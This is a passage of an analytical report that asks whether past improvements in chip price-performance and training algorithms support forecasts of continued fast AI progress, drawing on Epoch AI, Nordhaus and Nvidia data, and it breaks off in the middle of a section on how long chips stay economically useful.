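# Past speed-ups in computing hardware and algorithms as evidence for continued rapid AI improvement

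## The argument from past speed-ups, and the quantities it rests on

Current AI systems learn from examples in a process called training. A developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through a model, which is a program with many adjustable numbers, and specialised chips gradually change those numbers until the model's predictions improve. For the leading models, the main stage of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

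Today's AI models build on long-running improvements in both chips and training methods. Over many decades, chips have delivered more calculation for the same money. The best-known description of this trend is Moore's law, named after the engineer Gordon Moore, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady pace. Training methods have also improved, so researchers can now reach a given result with a small fraction of the calculation their predecessors needed.

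Many people conclude from these records that AI will keep improving quickly. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil reasoned this way from the falling cost of computing long before today's AI systems existed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what goes into AI development, presents a current version of the argument in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI describes progress as "dominated by scale" and says the trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

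### The premises

Set out in steps, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Chips have improved exponentially: the calculation that one dollar buys has grown by a roughly constant factor each year. This is an observation.
2. Algorithms have improved exponentially: the calculation it takes to reach a fixed result has shrunk by a roughly constant factor each year. This is also an observation, though analysts can make it only through estimates.
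3. AI ability has risen along with chips and algorithms, and because of them. "Along with" is an observation and "because of" is an inference.
4. Chips and algorithms will go on improving at something like their past rates. This is an inference.
5. Therefore AI will keep improving fast. This is the conclusion, and it is no firmer than premises 3 and 4.

In this report, a quantity grows "exponentially" if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, whether the factor is large or small.

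Premise 1 is the easiest to check, since chips have prices and specifications. Premise 2 is harder because algorithmic progress can't be measured directly. Researchers introduced better methods in the same years that they scaled up their training runs, which makes the two contributions hard to separate, as Epoch AI acknowledges in its summary of the 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

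On premise 3, the *International AI Safety Report* attributes the past decade's advances largely to bigger training runs. But a bigger run does not always produce a better model. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI judges that OpenAI very likely used less training compute on GPT-5 than on GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI credits new techniques in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training on most of the data. The premise is therefore plausible for hardware and methods together, but less so for either one alone.

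Someone can accept all of this and still reject premise 4 without contradiction. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) declined to comment on whether the trends they measured would continue, and Epoch AI's 2024 summary calls the future rate of algorithmic progress unclear.

The premises also mention chips and algorithms but leave out money. Developers have scaled up their training runs mainly by buying more chips and running them for longer, and anyone who ignores this will misjudge which trends have to continue for AI to keep improving rapidly.

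### Defining the quantities

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

"Training compute" normally covers only the final run that produces the released model, not the experiments and failed attempts before it. Epoch AI compared three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs made up less than half of each company's research-and-development spending on compute.

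Price-performance is the computing power bought by each inflation-adjusted dollar spent on chips. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) reports it in FLOP/s per dollar for GPUs, the chips developers mostly use for training. A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much has the same price-performance.

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed result. Better training data reduces that compute, as better programs do, so it matters whether a figure includes gains from data. The 3× a year in the worked example below does not separate the two sources, and an Epoch AI newsletter post on software progress in AI suggests that better data may account for most of such gains.

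*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two ways to look at this progress: less compute for the same capability, or more capability for the same compute. These usually go together, but distillation is an exception. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, which can greatly reduce the compute needed for an existing result but doesn't produce a model better than the teacher. DistilBERT, an early case that the newsletter post cites, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, though the 3% doesn't include the teacher's own training.

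The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which compute would have to grow for the old method to match it. Effective compute is the compute used multiplied by that factor, so it always depends on a base year. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get an equally good model with last year's methods. The compute-equivalent gain is 3, and the effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with last year as the base.

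*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) defines effective compute differently, as the amount of research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply by running AI researchers. That definition concerns the use of finished models, whereas the one used here concerns their training.

### From yearly factors to doubling times

Some authors report growth as a factor per year and others as a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double. For a requirement that falls, such as the compute for a fixed result, it is the time the requirement takes to halve. If a quantity grows by a factor *g* each year, then

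doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 / ln *g*, or about 8.3 / ln *g*.

Training compute that grows 5× a year doubles every 5.2 months (12 × ln 2 / ln 5). Conversely, a doubling time of *T* months means a yearly growth factor of 2 to the power 12/*T*. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every 8 months. This converts to an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, which people round to 3×. Their 95% interval of 5 to 14 months converts to 5.3× to 1.8× a year.

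Small differences in these rates compound. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth of training compute is 4× to 6× a year, equivalent to doubling every 6.0 to 4.6 months. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies compute by about 1,000 and the higher rate by nearly 7,800.

### The identity and a worked example

The quantities fit together in one equation:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending and run length × growth in price-performance × algorithmic progress.

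The terms multiply because each acts on the result of the others. More money buys more chips, better chips do more calculations per dollar, and better methods get more out of each calculation. In an early version of this estimate, Hernandez and Brown multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute of the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018 by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency in image recognition, to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They called this part of their paper more speculative than the rest.

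Newer numbers illustrate how these quantities combine. If training compute grows 5× a year (Epoch AI's September 2025 figure) and price-performance grows 1.49× a year (an estimate from Epoch AI's data on chip sales), then spending and longer runs have to supply the remaining factor of 5 / 1.49, or about 3.4× a year. If algorithmic progress is 3× a year, effective compute grows by 5 × 3, or 15× a year.

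The 15× is the product of three factors, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms. Epoch AI uses the same method to split the growth of training compute. For the 15×, ln 3.4 is about 1.22, ln 1.49 is 0.40 and ln 3 is 1.10, for a total of 2.72.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doubling time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and run length | 3.4× | 7 months | 45% |
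| Price-performance of chips | 1.49× | 21 months | 15% |
| Algorithmic progress | 3× | 7.6 months | 40% |
| Effective compute | 15× | 3.1 months | 100% |

Chips contribute least to the growth in effective compute. If budgets and run lengths stopped growing and nothing else changed, effective compute would still grow about 4.5× a year, from 1.49× for chips multiplied by 3× for algorithms. The dollar cost of training to a fixed result would fall at the same rate, since *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes falling training costs to the same two causes, cheaper compute and better algorithms.

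Old results get cheaper to reproduce even if nobody spends more, but advances in the most capable models have come with rising budgets. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train. If that budget grew 3.4× a year, it would reach about $19 billion after three years. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar pattern in the cost of running models. The price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of around 5 to 10 a year, but much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models.

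Part of the 3.4× comes from longer training runs, and this part is limited. Epoch AI finds that training time for the largest language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, which leaves about 2.4× for spending on chips. In Epoch AI's model, runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because developers do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Its central estimate is that runs will reach that length around 2027. If run length then stopped growing, the 15× would drop to about 11× unless developers compensated, for example by using more chips at once.

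In the worked example, the equation always balances because spending and run length are assigned whatever the other terms leave over. It also does not show how changing one term would affect another. The calculation of 4.5× with frozen budgets assumed that algorithms would improve at the same pace regardless of compute. But experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest that much of the measured progress came from scale-dependent improvements, which are changes of method whose compute-equivalent gain grows as developers use more compute. If that is right, freezing budgets would slow the algorithmic term too, and the 45% share for spending and run length is too low.

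The identity leaves out the compute used to run a system after training. Reasoning systems use more of it because they work through a problem in explicit steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report* counts this extra compute among the recent sources of gains.

### How disputed the inputs are

All three inputs are uncertain, and the algorithmic one is the most uncertain. The Epoch AI newsletter post collects estimates whose error bars run from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Its author's best guess, with better data and post-training included, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. At 10×, the identity gives effective compute growth of 50× a year, with algorithms supplying nearly 60% of it. The ends of the interval give effective compute growth of 10× and 250× a year. Tadepalli also finds that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude.

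The 3.4× for spending and run length is a remainder, so it helps to compare it with direct measurements. Epoch AI's dashboard shows training costs growing 3.5× a year, which is close, but a longer Epoch AI series that begins in 2016 shows only 2.4×. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the hardware cost of the leading machines grew 1.9× a year. That figure excludes longer runs, and including them at 1.4× a year raises it to about 2.7×. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports total compute spending growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, though those totals cover much more than final training runs. A range of 2.4× to 4× a year seems reasonable.

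Price-performance varies less, but the 1.49× figure covers only 2023 to 2025. It also counts operations weighted by the bit width of the numbers, whereas training compute is measured in plain FLOP. Epoch AI used 1.35× to estimate the longest sensible training run.

The 5× describes the largest training runs, which do not always yield the best models. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Growth of 5× a year over that period would have brought them to more than fifty times GPT-4's compute. The 15× is therefore a rate for the largest runs, and an unreliable guide to what went into the best models of those years.

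### Fast, faster, and still to come

People often conflate the claims that AI progress has been fast, that it has sped up, and that it will continue. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Progress has been fast if past growth rates were high, and even the lower estimates above support this for the inputs. Progress is speeding up only if the growth rate itself has risen, so that doubling times have shortened. Steady exponential growth is not speeding up in this sense, even though each year's absolute increase is larger than the last, and this probably causes most of the confusion. Different measures can also show different trends over the same years. Epoch AI's dashboard shows its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, rising 14 points a year at the frontier since the first reasoning models of September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning.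 It also shows hardware growth slowing, with the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter growing roughly 6× a year in 2023 and about 2.5× a year since 2024.

Premise 4 is that progress will continue, and no growth rate, steady or rising, establishes it. Projections often state this assumption as a condition. For example, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculates that the leading machine of June 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts of power if its trends continue. This calculation can be correct even if the trends stop and the machine is never built.

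Chips and models can remain useful after newer ones replace them, though people take quick replacement as a sign that the old ones have become worthless. According to Epoch AI's sales data, spending on Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to the next generation. These figures do not show how many of the older chips were still in use. An H100 does as many operations per second after its successor arrives as it did before, and its owner has reason to keep it running as long as the work is worth more than the electricity and upkeep. Quick replacement also does not show how large the improvement was, since buyers may switch for a modest gain as readily as for a tenfold one.

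## Price and performance records of computer chips

Premise 1 is that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown steadily. To test it, analysts must choose a performance measure, a price and a way to compare dollars from different years, and the growth rates they find depend on these choices.

### How analysts build the records

Performance figures usually come from manufacturers' datasheets. Epoch AI maintains a dataset of more than 180 AI accelerators (GPUs and other chips used for AI). It copies each chip's computing speed from its datasheet and takes release prices from news coverage and archives of hardware prices. Many entries in the dataset are incomplete.

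Prices are harder to determine than speeds because large buyers negotiate in private. For its newest series, Epoch AI estimates the prices of Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from reported transactions, executives' statements and the value of orders. Google and Amazon have mostly kept their chips for their own data centres, so Epoch AI estimates what they pay their manufacturing partners. These estimates make the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer, who would also pay Google's or Amazon's profit margin.

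Analysts then adjust for inflation. No price index covers AI hardware and services as a whole, so Our World in Data uses the US Consumer Price Index, after some debate within its team. Because this index tracks household purchases, the adjusted price reflects what else the buyer could have bought with the money. The adjustment makes little difference for recent years, where Epoch AI's newest growth rate for performance per dollar is 49% a year with it and 45% without. The records leave out the costs of electricity, cooling and buildings.

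### Two centuries of computing costs

The longest record is in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007), which compares 253 devices, from early mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, with arithmetic done by hand. A person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80 seconds scores 1 on its index. Nordhaus rated early machines by their speed of addition, computers built between the Second World War and about 1975 by a formula that combines speed with memory and word length, and later computers by standard test programs.

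By this measure, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after a trend break that Nordhaus dates to around 1944. Before then, computing improved by about 3% a year, which he thinks was close to the average for the whole economy.

Growth after 1944 was only loosely exponential. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates, which are noticeably lower than ordinary percentages when growth is fast. In ordinary percentages, performance per dollar grew about 45% a year from 1945 to 1980 and about 90% a year after that. His estimates by decade vary even more, from 24% a year in the decade after 1975 to 110% a year in the decade after 1985. He could not explain the slow period. Extrapolating one decade's growth rate to the next would have produced badly wrong forecasts more than once, although performance per dollar rose in every decade.

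Nordhaus chained together different tests to cover 150 years, so small errors could have built up. To check this, he had a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell computer. By the direct test, the machine was about 470 billion times as powerful as a person with pencil and paper, and by the chained index it was 410 billion times as powerful. That is very good agreement over such a long span. Nordhaus thinks the figures from before 1945 could have large errors.

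A bigger source of disagreement is what counts as the product. In US government indexes, the real price of computers fell by 23% to 31% a year (in logarithmic terms), compared with 50% to 58% in Nordhaus's series. The rates differ partly because a computer contains much more than its processor. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer built around it cost $809. Disk drives, ports and software made up much of the difference, and their prices probably fell more slowly than the processor's. AI servers raise the same problem, since buyers need memory and networking equipment as well as chips.

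In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) re-examined the cost of computation, including newer types of chip and cloud computing. They found that it has continued to fall rapidly, but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s.

### Moore's law and the end of faster clocks

Moore's law describes how many components fit on a chip, though the name is often used for all of this progress. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) expected a single chip to hold up to 65,000 components by 1975, which implied a doubling every year. He also expected the cost of each component to fall as the number rose. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* entry on the law.

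Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not the chip's speed or the price of a calculation. Nordhaus points out that computing costs were already falling rapidly two decades before Moore wrote. He also finds that between 1982 and 2001, computing power grew 18 percentage points a year faster than Moore's law implies. His comparison assumes that components double every 18 months, so the gap would be wider with Moore's own doubling time of two years.

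Speed could grow faster than the component count partly because smaller transistors also switched faster. A processor works in steps, and its clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. For decades, engineers who shrank transistors could also lower the voltage, which let them raise the clock speed without overheating the chip. The median machine in Nordhaus's data ran at 182 million steps per second in the 1990s and at 1.8 billion in 2000–2006.

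Gains in clock speed ended in the mid-2000s, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage enough to offset the extra heat. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) finds no significant change in the clock speed of AI chips released since 2010. The fastest in its dataset runs at about 2.2 billion cycles a second, only slightly above Nordhaus's median for 2000–2006. Transistors kept shrinking, and designers used the extra ones that fit on a chip to do more operations at once. AI benefits from this more than most software because training consists largely of multiplying matrices, which are large grids of numbers, and a chip can work on many entries at once.

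### The estimates of 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Epoch AI published its first estimate of how quickly GPU performance per dollar was improving. It combined two older datasets, covering 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grown about 33% a year. Earlier estimates for various processors ranged from a tenfold gain every 5 years to one every 15 years, equivalent to doubling about every 1.5 to 4.5 years.

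The doubling time depended on which GPUs were in the sample. It was 2.07 years for the 26 that AI researchers commonly used and 2.95 years for those with the best performance per dollar in each month. Epoch AI suspected that the shorter figure overstated progress because AI researchers had been moving to better GPUs as their budgets grew, and it recommended about 2.5 years as more reliable. It also rejected "Huang's law", Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, as strongly overstated for the period.

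Epoch AI's 2023 study of chips used in notable AI experiments found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, a growth rate of 39% a year. With only 33 chips in the sample, the confidence interval was 1.6 to 2.9 years. For chips that were only available to rent, Epoch AI estimated purchase prices from Google's cloud prices, assuming a 40% profit margin.

Both estimates count operations on 32-bit numbers, but AI developers had already begun to use shorter ones. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a gaming card, had the best 32-bit performance per dollar in the 2023 data. On 4-bit numbers, Nvidia's RTX 4090 delivered about ten times as much performance per dollar as the AMD card.

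### The sales-weighted series of August 2026

The earlier estimates gave each GPU model equal weight, whether it sold in huge numbers or hardly at all. In August 2026 Epoch AI published a series that is closer to what buyers actually got for their money. It covers 24 chips and runs from the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) / sum of (price × units sold).

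"Performance" here is peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. Doubling the operations per second by halving the length of the numbers therefore leaves performance unchanged.

Adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second at the start of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. An exponential trend fitted to the quarterly data for this period gives growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. The worked example for effective compute uses this 49% rate.

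The 49% annual growth rate covers a slow period and a fast one. Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100, took over the market. Two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, went from 20% of tracked spending in the last quarter of 2024 to 79% a year later. The GB300 delivers about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 does at its 2025 price. Price cuts on the H100 contributed much less. Epoch AI estimates that its price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025.

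The 49% is thus an average over a single change of product generation, and it depends on where the window starts and ends. Comparing just the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year. The fitted line gives a higher rate because it puts more weight on the steep stretch between them. Between the last two quarters, the average rose by about 2%, calculated from Epoch AI's figures, perhaps because most buyers had already switched to the new generation.

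A shift in spending between chip suppliers can also change the average. Nvidia earns a high margin, and Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 when Epoch AI values the TPU at Google's own cost. If more spending went to chips like the TPU, the average would rise even if no chip had improved.

### Whether the pace has risen

The successive estimates of 33%, 39% and 49% a year could differ this much even if the underlying pace had never changed, because they don't all use the same measure. The first two count 32-bit operations without the specialised matrix circuits that AI software uses, while the third includes those circuits and weights each chip by its sales.

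Epoch AI's 2026 analysis also compares chips over a longer period in consistent units. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted launch price of Nvidia's P100 from 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. That gain over about nine years averages 49% a year (37 to the power 1/9 is 1.49), the same as the recent rate.

A comparison of two chips is weak evidence, so it helps to split the nine years at the H100. From the P100 to the H100 at its 2023 price, the gain is about 13-fold over roughly seven years, or 44% a year. From the H100 to the GB300, it is 2.9-fold. If the H100 is dated to early 2023, the second gain took about two and a quarter years, or 60% a year. If the H100 is dated half a year earlier, when it was new, both rates are just under 50% a year, so these figures can't establish a speed-up.

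The underlying pace may have risen. The nine-year average includes the large gain from the matrix circuits Nvidia added to its chips after the P100, but the years 2023 to 2025 do not, so other improvements must have made up for it recently. This evidence again comes from one generation of chips.

| Source | Period | What a dollar buys | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1945–1980 | Standard computing tasks | 45% | 1.9 years |
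| Nordhaus | 1980–2006 | Standard computing tasks | 90% | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 2006–2021 | 32-bit operations, 470 GPUs | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 2010–2023 | 32-bit operations, 33 AI chips | 39% | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2016–2025 | Bit-operations, P100 to GB300 | 49% | 1.7 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2023–2025 | Bit-operations, weighted by sales | 49% | 1.7 years |

The current pace is well below the pace Nordhaus measured for 1980–2006, even though AI chips now receive far more money and attention than computers did then. The comparison is rough because his series covers general-purpose machines on varied tasks. Still, the records don't support the idea that chips are improving faster than ever.

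### What the gains consist of

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, compared the company's K20X of 2012 with its H100 in his Hot Chips keynote, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023). He found that the peak speed of a single chip at running AI models had grown about a thousandfold in ten years. In a later talk, *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), he extended the comparison to the B200, a Blackwell chip, for a gain of about 5,000-fold in twelve years.

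| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | Share of the thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× | 40% |
| Complex instructions, mainly for matrices | 12.5× | 12.5× | 37% |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× | 10% |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2× | – |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× | 100% |

More than three quarters of the thousandfold gain came from shorter numbers and complex instructions, and designers can get most of that improvement only once. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale, as in the worked example for effective compute.

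Shorter numbers gave the largest gain. A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits, but AI models work nearly as well with much less precise values. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs less circuitry, so more arithmetic units fit on a chip. According to NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law*, chips of the H100's generation switch between 8-bit and 16-bit formats as they work. The B200 can use 4-bit numbers, which can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit. Shorter numbers also reduce accuracy, and Epoch AI noted in 2023 that training often stayed at higher precision for this reason.

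Complex instructions save energy by doing more arithmetic for each instruction the chip has to fetch and decode. In Dally's example, fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), 20 times the 1.5 picojoules needed for a simple multiply-and-add. A matrix instruction multiplies whole blocks of numbers at once, which cuts this overhead to between 16% and 22%, so removing the rest would save less than a quarter of the energy.

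Sparsity means the chip skips multiplications by zero. Dally counts a factor of two for it, but users get this only if they set half of the relevant numbers in their model to zero. To skip half of the remaining work, they would have to set more of these numbers to zero.

Larger chips are a different case, because anyone with the money can add silicon. Manufacturing equipment limits a single piece to about 858 square millimetres, so Nvidia built the B200 from two pieces of the maximum size. Doubling the silicon doubles the performance of what Nvidia sells as one chip, but it improves performance per dollar only if the price less than doubles. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB200 costs around 1.4 times as much as an H100, so some of the recent gain in price-performance reflects Nvidia's pricing more than better circuits.

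Smaller transistors are the source of gains most closely tied to Moore's law, and they have the longest history of repeated improvement. Yet they contributed only a factor of 3 in twelve years, or about 10% a year. This figure probably understates their role, because matrix circuits need transistors too, and Epoch AI found in 2023 that the number of transistors on AI chips doubled every 2.9 years, or grew 11-fold in a decade. How much further designers can shrink transistors depends on physical limits and research effort.

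Dally attributes the fivefold gain from the H100 to the B200 to 4-bit numbers (2×), a second piece of silicon (2×) and slightly better transistors (1.2×), and none of it to complex instructions or sparsity. He expects a further tenfold improvement in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, but gives no date.

His totals also treat a 4-bit operation on the B200 as equal to a 32-bit operation on the K20X. Weighting operations by bits, as Epoch AI's series does, reduces the 5,000-fold gain to about 630-fold. Both figures are valid, but the larger one applies to users whose models run well on 4-bit numbers, while the smaller one measures the increase in the chip's raw work.

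### Peak and delivered performance

Datasheets give peak performance, the speed a chip would reach if all its arithmetic circuits were always busy. Epoch AI's 2023 study cites actual speeds of 20% to 70% of peak for AI training and 5% to 20% for common supercomputing work. The fraction reached depends on the model's size, the software, and how developers divide the work among chips.

If chips always reached the same fraction of their peak speed in practice, peak figures would overstate performance but still give the right growth rate. That fraction may change, because memory improves more slowly than arithmetic. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can fetch them. In the 2023 data, the bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every 4 years and their computing speed every 2.3 years. At those rates, computing speed would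 grow about 20-fold over ten years and bandwidth less than 6-fold. Engineers call this widening gap the memory wall.

The H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it has to do about 300 operations per byte to be fully used. Training usually comes closer to this because it reuses each number many times. A language model writing text for one user does only about one operation per byte, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for every new word. Developers raise this number by serving many users at once, but Epoch AI still describes memory bandwidth as a frequent bottleneck in running models. A price record based on arithmetic can therefore considerably overstate progress in running them.

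Energy efficiency has also lagged. In the 2023 study, 32-bit operations per watt doubled every 3 years for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds a doubling about every two years among leading chips, still slower than the 49% a year for performance per dollar. Dally's slides show efficiency rising 1,250-fold while speed rose 5,000-fold, which implies that one chip now draws about four times as much power. Because the price records leave out electricity, they somewhat overstate how fast the full cost of computing is falling.

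### The memory shortage of 2026

In 2026 memory also became scarce. Almost every computer and phone uses memory chips called DRAM, and AI chips use a fast, stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took over 90% of the world's HBM in 2025, measured by value, and a similar share of the capacity for advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. They took only about 12% of advanced processor silicon output. So memory and packaging were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025.

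Memory was already the largest component cost of AI chips before memory prices jumped. According to Epoch AI, its share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while the processor silicon accounted for 13% to 14%. Most of this spending therefore goes to a part whose performance has improved more slowly than the chip's arithmetic speed.

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, published in November 2026, reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that global DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier. Shipments grew only about 4%, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. The research firm TrendForce puts revenue for the quarter at more than $192.6 billion, according to Megaobzor's *Samsung сохранила лидерство на рынке памяти*. TrendForce forecasts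 that contract prices, including those for high-bandwidth memory, will rise a further 15% to 20% in a quarter, even though long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of the memory customers buy.

AI chips have become more expensive. In August 2026 Nvidia told customers that systems shipped from early 2027, including those with its current Grace Blackwell and new Vera Rubin chips, would cost over 15% more, according to Fortune's *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (2026). Morganbesser (2026), in *Nvidia says it’s raising some prices more than 15%*, attributes the increase to memory costs. TechRadar's *This is no longer just about RAM and SSDs* reports that the price of a gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5070, also rose 30% in two months in the United States.

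A 15% price rise cuts performance per dollar by 13%. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year, this would undo about four months of progress, so the announced increase is small compared with the gain from a new generation of chips. Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 and does not yet cover the effect of the shortage. An updated version would still miss part of the increase, because its prices exclude the rest of the server, which contains much of the ordinary DRAM.

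Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* reports that the memory chip shortage is likely to continue at least until new factories open in 2028, and that Counterpoint expects DRAM production capacity to grow 50% between 2026 and 2028. SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, has sold out of DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029, and its chief financial officer expects the constraint to continue through 2030. If memory prices keep rising, performance per dollar could stagnate for a while even as chips get faster.

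## How quickly chips and models are displaced in use

New AI chips quickly replace old ones in sales. In the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia's H100 and H200 accounted for about 71% of spending on the chips that Epoch AI tracks. Five quarters later, their share was 1%. The GB200 that followed them was overtaken even sooner. Its sales began at the end of 2024, and by the third quarter of 2025 buyers were spending 1.8 times as much on its successor, the GB300.

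The improvements behind these switches were often modest. When the H100 displaced the A100 in 2023, it offered about 28% more peak performance per dollar, according to the same data. The GB200 offered 77% more than the H100, and the GB300 about a third more than the GB200.

Sales also depend on what buyers can get. Google's TPU v6e accounted for less than 3% of spending in the last quarter of 2025 because Google did not sell it to other companies, even though its performance per dollar was far better when measured at Google's own cost. Nvidia made the A100 only from 2020 to 2024, according to Goedecke, so buyers could not order newly made ones after that.

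### How long installed chips stay in use

Chips can stay in use for years after people stop ordering them, even for training the largest models. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. The median was 3.9 years for the five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years, and 2.6 years for seven older designs. Epoch AI excluded chips that developers had used for such a model in the previous seven months, which probably biases the figures downwards because the longest-lived chips are the most likely to still be in use.

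Older chips then move to less demanding work, mostly inference (running finished models). theCUBE Research calls this the "value cascade". Cloud companies have kept chips in use this way for seven years or more. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud rented out Nvidia's P100, a chip from 2016, until September 2026. Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft retired its V100 servers about seven and a half years after that chip's launch.

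Few chips seem to break before then. Zeoli cites records from NCSA, an American supercomputing centre, which replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on just two replacements, so it is very uncertain. People also cite a much higher failure rate of 9% a year, but it comes from Meta's count of interruptions during a training run, and Zeoli points out that most memory errors need only a software repair and a restart.

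### When it pays to retire a chip

If chips rarely wear out, their owners have to decide when to switch them off. The purchase price of an old chip is already gone, so only future costs matter. The chip is worth running as long as

running cost per unit of work on the old chip < (running cost + purchase cost) per unit of work on a new chip.

Running cost means electricity, cooling, space and upkeep. The comparison also includes the new chip's purchase cost, spread over the hours it will work, because the owner can still choose not to buy it.

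| | Old chip | New chip |
|---|---|---|
| Work per hour | 1 unit | 3 units |
| Power, including cooling | 1 kW | 1.5 kW |
| Running cost per hour | $0.40 | $0.60 |
| Purchase cost per hour of use | $1.50 (already spent) | $2.40 |
| Running cost per unit of work | $0.40 | $0.20 |
| Full cost per unit of work | $1.90 | $1.00 |

Nobody would now buy the old chip at its original price, because work on it would cost almost twice as much as on the new one. But an owner who replaced a working old chip with the new one would pay $1.00 for work that currently costs $0.40. Owners can therefore keep using all their old chips even after sales of them stop.

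The old chip is worth replacing once the full cost of work on the newest chip falls below $0.40. If that cost starts at $1.00 and follows the recent 49% annual growth in performance per dollar, it falls by a third each year and reaches $0.40 in 2.3 years.

The same reasoning gives a chip's whole economic life. If running cost is a fraction *s* of the full cost when the chip is new, and each year a dollar buys *g* times as much work on the latest chips, then

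economic life in years = ln(1/*s*) / ln *g*.

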